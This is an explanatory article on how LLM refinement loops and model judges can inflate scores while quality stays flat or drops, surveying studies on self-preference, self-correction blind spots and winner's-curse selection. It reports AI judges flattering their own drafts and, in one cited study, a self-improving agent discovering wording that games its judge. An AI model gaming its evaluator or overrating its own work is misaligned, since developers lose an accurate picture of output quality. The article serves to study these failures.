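# How AI self-evaluation and multi-agent refinement can lower output quality without automated judges noticing

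## What a refinement loop is and how quality can fall unnoticed

In a refinement loop, a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to instructions) drafts a piece of work, receives criticism or a score, revises the draft, and repeats the process. The criticism usually comes from a language model too, often the same one. Developers run such loops on code, translations, support reports and web pages. The model that guides the revisions is often also the only check on whether they helped, so the scores it gives can rise round after round while the work stays the same or gets worse.

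### One loop, step by step

The usual refinement loop goes back to Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which one model alternates between two prompts, one for giving feedback on its latest output and one for revising the output based on that feedback. The model gets no further training. The method was inspired by how people revise their own drafts, for example by rereading a curt email to a colleague and softening it before sending.

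The paper *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this procedure to translation, and one of its examples shows every part of the loop. The source is a Yoruba sentence about a diabetes experiment. The correct translation is that the researchers now have four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are.

GPT-4's first translation reversed the meaning of the source text, saying that four rats without diabetes had developed it. GPT-4 then listed the errors in its translation and scored it, deducting one point for each minor error and five for each major one, on a scale from 0 (perfect) down to −25. Both GPT-4 and a human rater gave the draft −11. GPT-4's revision said that four "healthy" rats had developed diabetes. GPT-4 scored this version −10, while the human gave it −12. The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score improved, so it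 accepted the slightly worse translation. In the next round, the rats were "non-diabetic" but had still developed diabetes. GPT-4 gave this version a perfect 0, while the human gave it −11. A loop of this kind stops after a preset number of rounds, and GPT-4's scores would not have prompted anyone to check the result.

GPT-4 is the in-loop judge in this example, meaning the model whose scores or criticism steer the revisions. The human rater supplied an outside measure, which is a measure of quality that the loop neither sees nor optimises. Subtract the outside measure from the judge's score on the same scale and the result is the judge-truth gap, here 0, then 2, then 11. Xu and colleagues define the same quantity for a whole set of outputs, as an average over n of them:

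gap = (1/n) × Σ (judge's expected score for output *i* − true quality of output *i*)

A positive gap means that the judge flatters the work.

Loops differ in how they accept revisions and when they stop. Some have no acceptance rule, so each revision replaces the previous draft. The AWS guide *Evaluator reflect-refine loop patterns* describes a cycle that ends when the output satisfies preset criteria or wins approval, or when the allowed number of retries runs out. In practice, loops often run until they reach the limit. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a system that analyses technical support tickets in up to five rounds. Its judge approved the first draft for 6.8% of 987 tickets, while 68.3% of the tickets used all five rounds.

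Shrivastava (2026) writes in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* that most loops run for a fixed number of rounds and return the last draft, which assumes that the last draft is the best. Shrivastava tested this assumption on 60 questions that require combining several facts. A single draft scored 0.03 higher than the sixth round on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the noise, and used 86% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote and scored the answers, though it had the correct answer for comparison. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that the extra rounds help, but the scores are a poor measure of how good any of the drafts were.

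### Variants of the loop

Self-Refine uses one model in every role. A common alternative is to use separate agents for writing and criticism. An agent is a model with its own instructions and often its own tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this the evaluator-optimizer pattern in *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026). One practical reason to separate the roles, according to an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, is that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Separation doesn't remove the leniency, since the critic is still a language model judging a language model's output. But the post's author found it much easier to tune a standalone critic to be sceptical than to make a writer critical of its own work.

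Work can also pass through a chain of specialized agents. *MetaGPT* (2023) imitates a software company with five roles. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager issues a task list, and an engineer writes the code. A quality-assurance agent then writes tests, runs the code and debugs it, for up to five rounds. No code is run until this last stage, after the requirements and design have shaped all the later work.

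In debate, several copies of a model answer the same question separately, then read and criticise one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported better results than single-model methods on six tasks. The study measured performance on the tasks, not a judge's opinion of the debate, and its models are now several generations old.

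In best-of-N selection, the model writes N candidates without revising them, and a judge picks the one it scores highest. The winner therefore has a high score whether or not the judge chose well.

The most far-reaching variant trains the model on its own judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each prompt and score them. They trained the next version of the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses, and that version then repeated the process. After three rounds, the model beat several well-known systems on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by a language model outside the loop rather than by humans. Judging mistakes matter more in this variant than in the others because they end up in the model's weights, not just in one document.

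### Why people use these loops

Refinement loops often work, and in the cases where they do, answers tend to be easier to check than to produce. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on its own judgments of number puzzles and integration problems. Performance rose by 8%, and the gains held up under formal verification, so the judge's signal and an outside measure improved together. Integration suits the method unusually well because checking an integral only takes differentiation, while finding one can take ingenuity.

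Measured data can play the same part. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 proposed equations for how materials such as skin and brain tissue respond to force. A program computed how well each proposal fitted experimental data, so the scores didn't depend on a model's opinion. For skin, the average fit improved with every round. For brain tissue, it improved a little after the first refinement and not at all after the second. A good test suite provides a similar check on code, because confident comments don't affect whether the tests pass.

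Loops can improve results on looser tasks too. Anthropic's March 2026 post describes two attempts to build a tool for making retro video games, one by a single agent and one by a team of planner, generator and evaluator, all running on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input. The team's game was playable, but cost more than 20 times as much to produce. Only one person compared the games, and not blind, but it is hard to misjudge whether a game responds to its controls. In separate web design experiments, the post's author regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, even though the evaluator's scores generally rose.

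The other reason is that the alternative, human grading, is expensive. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats it as the gold standard but notes that it is slow, costly and often needs experts. Few companies would pay a specialist to read five drafts of every support ticket reply. Anthropic's workflow guide still advises developers to add an evaluator loop only when they can measure the improvement, and to use a deterministic tool where one exists.

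### How far a model can stand in for a human judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) helped establish the practice of using a language model to grade text, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In the three forms they described, the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4's preferences matched those of humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. This result did much to make the practice respectable.

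Zheng and colleagues also found that judges favoured whichever answer came first and favoured padded answers. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it was given a reference solution. Most in-loop judges are reference-free, meaning they have no correct answer to compare with, because a developer who already had one would have little need for the loop.

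The evidence on how well newer judges agree with human raters is mixed. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges agreed with a panel of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used human-rights cases, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with one another far more than the human raters did, and the best of them reached a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. On 50 medical questions with missing information, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found all four of its model judges more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

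Some of this spread comes from differences between the human raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. An agreement figure therefore means little unless we know who the raters were.

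All five of these studies compared judges' assessments with people's, but only on finished outputs, outside a refinement loop. In a loop, the judge has the harder task of ranking slightly different drafts of the same thing. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, points out that a judge can fail at this even when it tracks quality well across a large and varied set of outputs.

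### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Exam results, for example, indicate how well pupils know a subject until the school teaches only to the exam. Scores can then rise without pupils knowing the subject any better.

Reward hacking is the same problem in machine learning: a system earns a higher score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than by doing the task better. It requires no intent to cheat, and Pan, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that it doesn't require training either. A loop that rewrites text to score higher with an imperfect judge is optimising against that judge, even though the model's weights don't change.

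The judge's score equals true quality plus the judge-truth gap, so a higher score can come from better quality, a larger gap, or both. The loop uses only the total score, so it can't distinguish between them. Early on, real improvements may be easy to find. Once they run out, it is easier to raise the score with wording that the judge happens to rate highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that found such wording without being prompted to. Its developers then spent six rounds trying to repair a judge of code quality, checking it against 54 expert-labelled code repositories. Four rounds of tightening the grading instructions brought no improvement. The only gain came from making the judge write out its reasons before giving a score.

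### Three outcomes that look alike

People often say that loops "make things worse" when they could mean any of three different findings. The invented scores below, on a ten-point scale, show the differences. The readers are people who rate each version without knowing which round it came from.

| Round | Loop A: judge | Loop A: readers | Loop B: judge | Loop B: readers | Loop C: judge | Loop C: readers |
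|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | none | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.3 | none | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 6.0 | none | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | none | 5.3 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 5.1 | none | 5.0 |

In loop A the score rises while quality stays flat, which wastes computing and creates false confidence. GPT-4's diabetic rats are a real example. In loop B quality improves briefly in round 2 and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Pan and colleagues saw something close to this with GPT-3.5, whose scores for its own edited essays stayed high while human ratings dropped in the last round. Loop C has no judge. An agent polishes or passes on a document several times and its quality falls. The readers' ratings in the table are invented, and in a real case nobody would have collected them either. The drop would go unnoticed because nobody checked,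 so loop C doesn't show whether a judge would have caught it.

Real systems can mix these cases, because a judge may score one aspect and ignore another. ASTRA's judge checks whether a report covers everything it should, not whether the diagnosis is right. Over five rounds, completeness rose slightly, but general explanation replaced error codes and parameter values in the reports.

To show directly that quality fell unnoticed, a study must record both the judge's scores and real quality. Readers can't use the scores alone to distinguish loop A from loop B, or either from real improvement. If a study records only real quality, it can show a decline but not that the judge missed it.

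Kim's study used a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to turn pictures of tables into web code. On 476 financial tables, average accuracy against the stored correct versions fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over seven revisions. About 12% of the tables were severely damaged, and the judge failed to detect the damage. Part of the fall reflects differences in formatting between the model's output and the dataset, but a measure of table structure alone also declined in the damaged examples. In a second collection of 272 tables, 26% got worse and 21% got better, but the average barely moved, so a developer watching only the average would have thought the loop was harmless.

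## Judges that share the writer's model or conversation

The in-loop judge is often the same model as the writer and often reads the same conversation, including the earlier drafts, the earlier feedback and its own earlier scores. A developer needs to know which kind of sharing does the harm. If it is sharing the model, the loop needs a different model as judge, but if it is sharing the conversation, a new session with the same model may be enough, and that is easy to set up. Two studies from 2024 recorded both the judge's scores and an outside measure, and their results differ somewhat.

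### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 human-written college application essays and used one model as both judge and author. In each round, the model scored an essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, added an overall score and wrote suggestions. It then rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original.

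The researchers also varied how much of the conversation they gave the author and the judge. Each received either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations. Each combination covered 23 essays, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced 92 sequences of drafts.

The online judge was the in-loop judge, which scored each draft with the earlier rounds in its context. The offline judge was the same model with the same rubric, but it was given one essay at a time and its scores never reached the author. Twenty-three human raters, who had humanities degrees or taught humanities subjects, provided the outside measure. Three of them scored each essay using the same rubric. No rater saw two drafts from the same sequence, so none could reward a draft for looking better than the one before it.

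For GPT-3.5, the online judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. Once editing began, the online judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. Both judges were the same model, so if the online judge's high scores came simply from a bias toward GPT-3.5's own prose, or from an inability to detect its flaws, the offline judge should have overrated the essays too.

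The results for the four combinations are harder to interpret. The gap between judge and humans was statistically significant when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. It was not significant when they saw different numbers. When the author saw only one round, a judge that saw three stayed closer to the humans than a judge that saw one. This is odd if old scores simply pull new ones upwards, because the judge that saw three rounds had more old scores to read. Pan and colleagues suggest that identical contexts lead author and judge to misread the rubric in the same ways. But each combination contained only 23 essays, and a real gap may not reach significance in a sample that small, so the offline result is better supported.

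GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the effect. Its online scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling, so the online scores overstated a real improvement. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, but they compared only two models, both now several generations old.

With GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric item on which human scores kept rising along with the judge's. For depth, details and style, human scores levelled off after a single round or fell in the last few. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the author and judge being the same model and relying on the same shortcuts, so a change it wrongly favors as author it also scores highly as judge. Grammar leaves less room for this because fixing a missing full stop improves the essay for every reader. An extra adjective may make a scene more vivid or may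 just be padding, and the loop has no standard other than the judge's taste for telling which.

### The translation experiment

Xu and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, wrote short texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solved maths problems.

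Their first statistic, bias, is the average judge-truth gap. An average can mislead, though. A judge that slightly overrates most outputs and badly underrates a few can have an average gap of zero and still approve a lot of mediocre work. So Xu and colleagues added a second statistic, distance skewness, which measures how lopsided the errors are:

dSkew = 1 − (Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (Σ |xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|)

In the formula, *x* is the judge-truth gap for one output, both sums run over all pairs of outputs, and γ is the point around which symmetry is tested, in this case zero. If the gaps on four outputs are +1, +1, −1 and −1, they are symmetric around zero and the formula gives 0. Gaps of +1, +1, +1 and −3 also average zero, but they are not symmetric, and the formula gives 0.33. If the judge overrates every output by the same amount, the result is 1.

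For each model, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from before refinement and 50 from after ten rounds, comparing each with a reference translation. The scale is the same as in the diabetic mice example, where 0 means a perfect translation.

| Model | Student's score, round 0 | Student's score, round 10 | Model's own score, round 0 | Model's own score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
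| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

GPT-4's bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 and its skewness from 0.452 to 0.692, while the student's scores for the translations barely changed. By round ten, GPT-4 was deducting about half a point per translation, less than the penalty for one minor error, while the student was deducting the equivalent of three major errors. The score for Gemini's translations fell by one point, but one rater and 50 sentences are too few to show that the translations got worse. The gap between the model's scores and the student's grew far too much to dismiss for that reason.

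Apart from this check, most of the study's ground truth was automatic. For translation, it came from BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by its similarity to a reference, with the scores converted to the human scale. For the other two tasks, simple programs checked whether the text contained every concept and whether the final answer was right. These checks are reliable because they have definite answers, such as whether a word is in the text. BLEURT only estimates human judgment, though its scores matched the student's finding that the translations weren't improving.

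Revisions can improve the output even when the gap grows. GPT-3.5's first attempts at the concept task included every concept only about 2% of the time, compared with around 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate rose even faster. In translation, the English became more fluent and easier to understand by another automatic measure, but it was no more faithful to the source, and smooth English can make a mistranslation harder to notice.

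Two follow-up experiments give more evidence about the cause. In one, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations from a separate system, with instructions to change the style rather than improve the quality. BLEURT scores fell, but the models judged the text more favourably relative to its quality than before. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before rewriting them.

In the other, the models received criticism from InstructScore, a program that had access to the correct translation. It marked the location and severity of each error but didn't supply corrections. With this feedback, GPT-4 repaired the sentence about the diabetic mice in two rounds, and the human score went from −11 to −2 to −1. Marking the exact words that are wrong is a large hint, but GPT-4 was clearly able to translate the sentence well, and it had never done so using its own criticism.

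At each step of Xu and colleagues' loop, the model saw only the latest draft or feedback, not the long shared history that seemed to matter in the essay experiment. The gap still grew, so a shared conversation can't be the only cause. One possible reason is that the loop kept only revisions that raised the model's own score, including any it mistakenly scored higher.

### Four candidate causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model might overrate its own work. The table shows what should happen under each one when a developer changes the judge. In a real loop, all of them could apply at once.

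| Cause | What goes wrong | Same model in a new session | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | The judge picks up on its own style and scores it higher | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Shared blind spots | The judge lacks the same knowledge that the writer lacked | Doesn't help | Helps if the new model makes different mistakes |
| Anchoring on the conversation | Earlier drafts, praise and scores pull the next score towards them | Helps | Doesn't help if the new judge reads the conversation |
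| Failure to correct its own errors | The model could fix the mistake, but doesn't when the mistake is in its own earlier output | Helps | Helps |

Pan and colleagues' result with an offline judge is consistent with anchoring or the failure to correct. The paraphrasing experiment fits self-recognition better, because the models hadn't written the original translations and paraphrasing had only changed the style to theirs. Experiments need to hold the quality of the work constant to distinguish between these causes.

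### Separating self-preference from real quality

*Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge that scores its own answers above other models' answers may simply have written better ones. Early studies of self-preference often missed this. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with it by subtracting a "gold judgment" of each answer from the judge's own score, much as Xu and colleagues did with human and automatic scores. The gold judgments came from other language models, so this method compares one model's scores with those of several others.

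In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also found that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and might have picked anyone's wrong answer for the same reason. To control for this, they use questions that the judge model got wrong. They have the judge choose between its own wrong answer and a better one from another model, and record the probability that it votes for its own. They then replace its answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability that the judge votes for that one. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

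They reran four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that the old methods had measured also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. For example, on a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers an average 68% chance of beating the better answer, compared with about 50% for other models' wrong answers. That leaves 17 points of real self-preference, which the larger Qwen models showed on several tests. But GPT-4, which earlier work had reported as favouring its own news summaries, favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own.

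The judged answers were finished work rather than drafts in a loop, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The maths, code and multiple-choice tasks had known correct answers, while other models supplied the labels for the more subjective tasks. The finding bears more on why bad work gets through than on whether it does, because a judge that gives wrong answers an even chance will pass some of it whoever wrote it. If the main problem is that the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, hiding the author's identity won't fix it.

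An earlier experiment supports the idea of shared blind spots. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write several answers to each question and then choose the best. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers were not significantly better than answers picked at random from the same set. Choosing raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 93.6% to 94.3% on school maths problems and lowered Llama 2 7B's from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. The study measured accuracy on most tasks but used language models to grade the answers on two.

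The researchers then made the wrong answers easier to spot by replacing wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, and multiplying or dividing wrong maths answers by 100. The models now chose much better. So they could tell a good answer from a bad one, but not when the bad one was a mistake they found plausible enough to make themselves. Stronger models did somewhat better in the original test, but the newest models in it were from 2024.

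### Recognising its own style

The evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference comes mainly from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they showed that models better at recognising their own outputs also favoured them more, and that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) increased both tendencies together. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this experiment, the self-preference disappeared, so the correlation may have had another cause.

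Newer evidence is consistent with the idea that judges favour their own outputs because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked each judge to guess whether it had written each output. Self-preference was stronger for outputs that the judge correctly recognised as its own, particularly on a coding benchmark. A competing explanation is familiarity: models may favour predictable text, whoever wrote it. When the researchers compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge, self-preference remained on the coding benchmark but almost disappeared on a medical one.

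In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films. One description in each pair was written by a person and the other by one of the same five models. If models favour their own style, each should choose its own descriptions more often than the other models choose them. On average, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the data are public and came from other researchers.

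Using a judge from another company may not fully solve this problem. Such a judge may not favour the writer's style in particular, but it may still favour model-written prose in general, which human readers don't. Żatuchin also cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, so a model from the writer's family is an especially doubtful choice of judge.

Choosing a stronger model doesn't reliably reduce self-preference bias either. Xu and colleagues found that the bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after five rounds, while that of the smaller Llama 2 models kept growing. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality across 20 models and found that greater capability was often unrelated to lower bias, or was associated with higher bias. Some models underrated their own answers.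 Żatuchin, summarising the same study, counts nine judges that did so and eight that favoured their own answers.

### The effect of a label

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All the models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale. Because the models wrote no new text, judges could not recognise a model by its phrasing, although each model's choices did follow a distinctive pattern.

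When selections had no names attached, seven of the ten models scored their own higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi K2.6's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. They also left out two judges whose scores barely varied, with at least 81% of each judge's ratings falling on two neighbouring points of the scale. Self-preference was then 0.003 points. It was 0.18 points with those two judges included, but a further analysis of all ten, which let the effect differ between judges, found no significant self-preference overall.

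The judges then scored selections labelled, sometimes falsely, as their own or as another language model's. They scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's, and whether the label was true made no detectable difference. Most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. In a second test, on research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

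Chae and colleagues had no human ratings, so they couldn't tell which label moved scores further from the truth. But at least one label must have distorted the scores, because the same selection can't deserve two different scores. Refinement loops often add a label of this kind by accident. When a model reviews a draft from earlier in the same conversation, the conversation's format marks the draft as the model's own. This may partly explain why the online and offline judges differed in the essay experiment, though Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels.

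### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

The format of the conversation can also affect whether a model corrects a plain mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui compared how often the model reached the right answer in each case:

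blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 20% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The average across 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models corrected the same errors when they came from the user, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the blind spot.

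Tsui traces the problem to training. People who write example answers for models usually provide polished ones that don't show a mistake being corrected. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on". Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% without further training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and train on many examples of self-correction, showed little or no blind spot.

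The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, which the models weren't necessarily prone to making, so it isn't the share of errors that a refinement loop misses. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them after seeing them in a user's message. They knew how to fix at least that many, and possibly more, since some of the other failures may also have had causes besides ignorance. The main test also had the model continue writing after the error, whereas a loop stops and asks for criticism, and that request may have some of the same effect as "Wait". *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a review in a fresh session removes the blind spot by presenting the draft as outside text, but its experiments didn't measure the blind spot.

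### Tests that found no such bias

Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. The title of their paper, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gives the result. They used prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as answering in capital letters or including a particular word, so there could be no dispute about what counted as a correction. For each draft that broke a requirement, they found a small edit that fixed the problem and, according to the checker, broke nothing else. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

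Across 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the writers were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept correction. In 38 of their 39 rejections, the writers objected to a flaw in the edit, such as a required name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, and in the other the writer simply preferred the original.

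The comparison has weaknesses. The outsiders' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they were judging, largely because some outsider models were much stricter than others. Guey and Bougault say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. They also used mid-tier models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because frontier models made too few mistakes on these prompts. Every edit in the test was a good one, so the experiment shows that writers don't resist valid corrections. It doesn't test whether they approve bad revisions, as GPT-4 did with the diabetic mice.

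Even so, the result fits the essay experiment, in which the judge and readers continued to agree about grammar but disagreed about depth and style. Self-preference seems to affect judgments less when a rule determines the answer.

Self-scores don't always rise. Jiang and colleagues reran five of the original Self-Refine tasks and had the model score every refined output. When the task was to invent acronyms or reply in a dialogue, the model often scored its refined version lower than the earlier one. In direct comparisons, it chose the refined version between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. This part of the study recorded only the model's own judgments, so it doesn't show whether the revisions were any good. Xu and colleagues' loop would have discarded the lower-scoring revisions, so its recorded scores would only have gone up.

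## How choosing by judge score raises the score without raising quality

A loop that keeps its highest-scoring version can report progress even when its judge is unbiased and none of the revisions helps. Suppose that a loop produces six versions of a report and all six deserve a 7. The judge is right on average, but its scores vary randomly from one reading to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 6.5 and 7.5. One version gets the luckiest score, and the loop keeps it. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average size of the error:

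overstatement = standard deviation of the noise × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

For six draws the expected maximum is about 1.27, so the version the loop keeps scores 7.63 on average, and the extra 0.63 points are luck. Luck adds 0.28 points when choosing between two versions and 0.88 when choosing among sixteen. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

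Noise of this size is realistic. In tests for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, a judge's repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point on a ten-point scale. Averages can hide this noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged judge on unchanged answers moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. Changes in individual outcomes affect a refinement loop because it acts on one comparison at a time.

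If the judge scores the winning report again, the new score won't benefit from the luck that raised the first one, and will be 7 on average. The developer would then see that making six versions had achieved nothing. But rescoring can't remove systematic error. A judge that gives every report with bullet points an extra point will do so every time. In the MÖVE tests, different judges' scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much as one judge's repeated scores, and the differences ran in consistent directions, so at least some of those judges must have had errors that no amount of rescoring would reveal.

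In practice the versions will differ a little in quality, so part of the winner's lead will be real. How much of it is real depends on the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from quality rather than error. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, reliability is one half. The top-scoring version of six then leads the average by about 0.90 points, of which about 0.45 come from higher quality.

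### Keeping whatever scores better

Many loops compare each revision with the current version and keep the revision if it scores higher. Noise in the scores can then cause the loop to accept a revision that makes the work worse. Suppose a revision lowers quality by half a point and the noise in the comparison also has a standard deviation of half a point. The revision still scores higher 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain averages 0.26 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show that if most revisions are slightly harmful and the loop measures again every round, quality drifts downwards while every accepted change looks like an improvement.

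In the experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. Each round, the loop produced four rewrites and scored each by the share of correct answers it led to on the same small set of items. The answers were known, so the scores didn't depend on a judge's preferences. A separate set of 600 items measured accuracy outside the loop. When the loop used 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on the separate set. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

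The loops made real progress when they started from a crude one-sentence instruction, mostly in the first rewrite. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites in the exploratory runs improved on the current version. When Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, started from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks with 16 items, but accuracy on the separate set changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

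Hu and Tang measured both the loop's score and real quality, and found a lot of false progress but no reliable decline. One task showed a loss in the exploratory runs, but the loss didn't recur in a larger study whose design they had fixed in advance. They suggest that reusing the items may offer some protection, because when the current version gets a lucky score, the next one has to beat that score. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average overstatement, as expected from the argument about rescoring, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

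### Telling similar drafts apart

How much of the winner's lead is real depends on whether the judge can rank answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with an August 2025 version of GPT-5. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores included in the data.

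Across all the answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would accept as good enough. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have given. GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

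GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons between answers ended in a tie. On 7,000 pairs, it captured 61% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly and 21% when it scored them separately. Some of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg tested single choices rather than a loop, and most of the answers came from different models or different instructions to the same model. Successive drafts in a loop are probably more alike and harder to rank.

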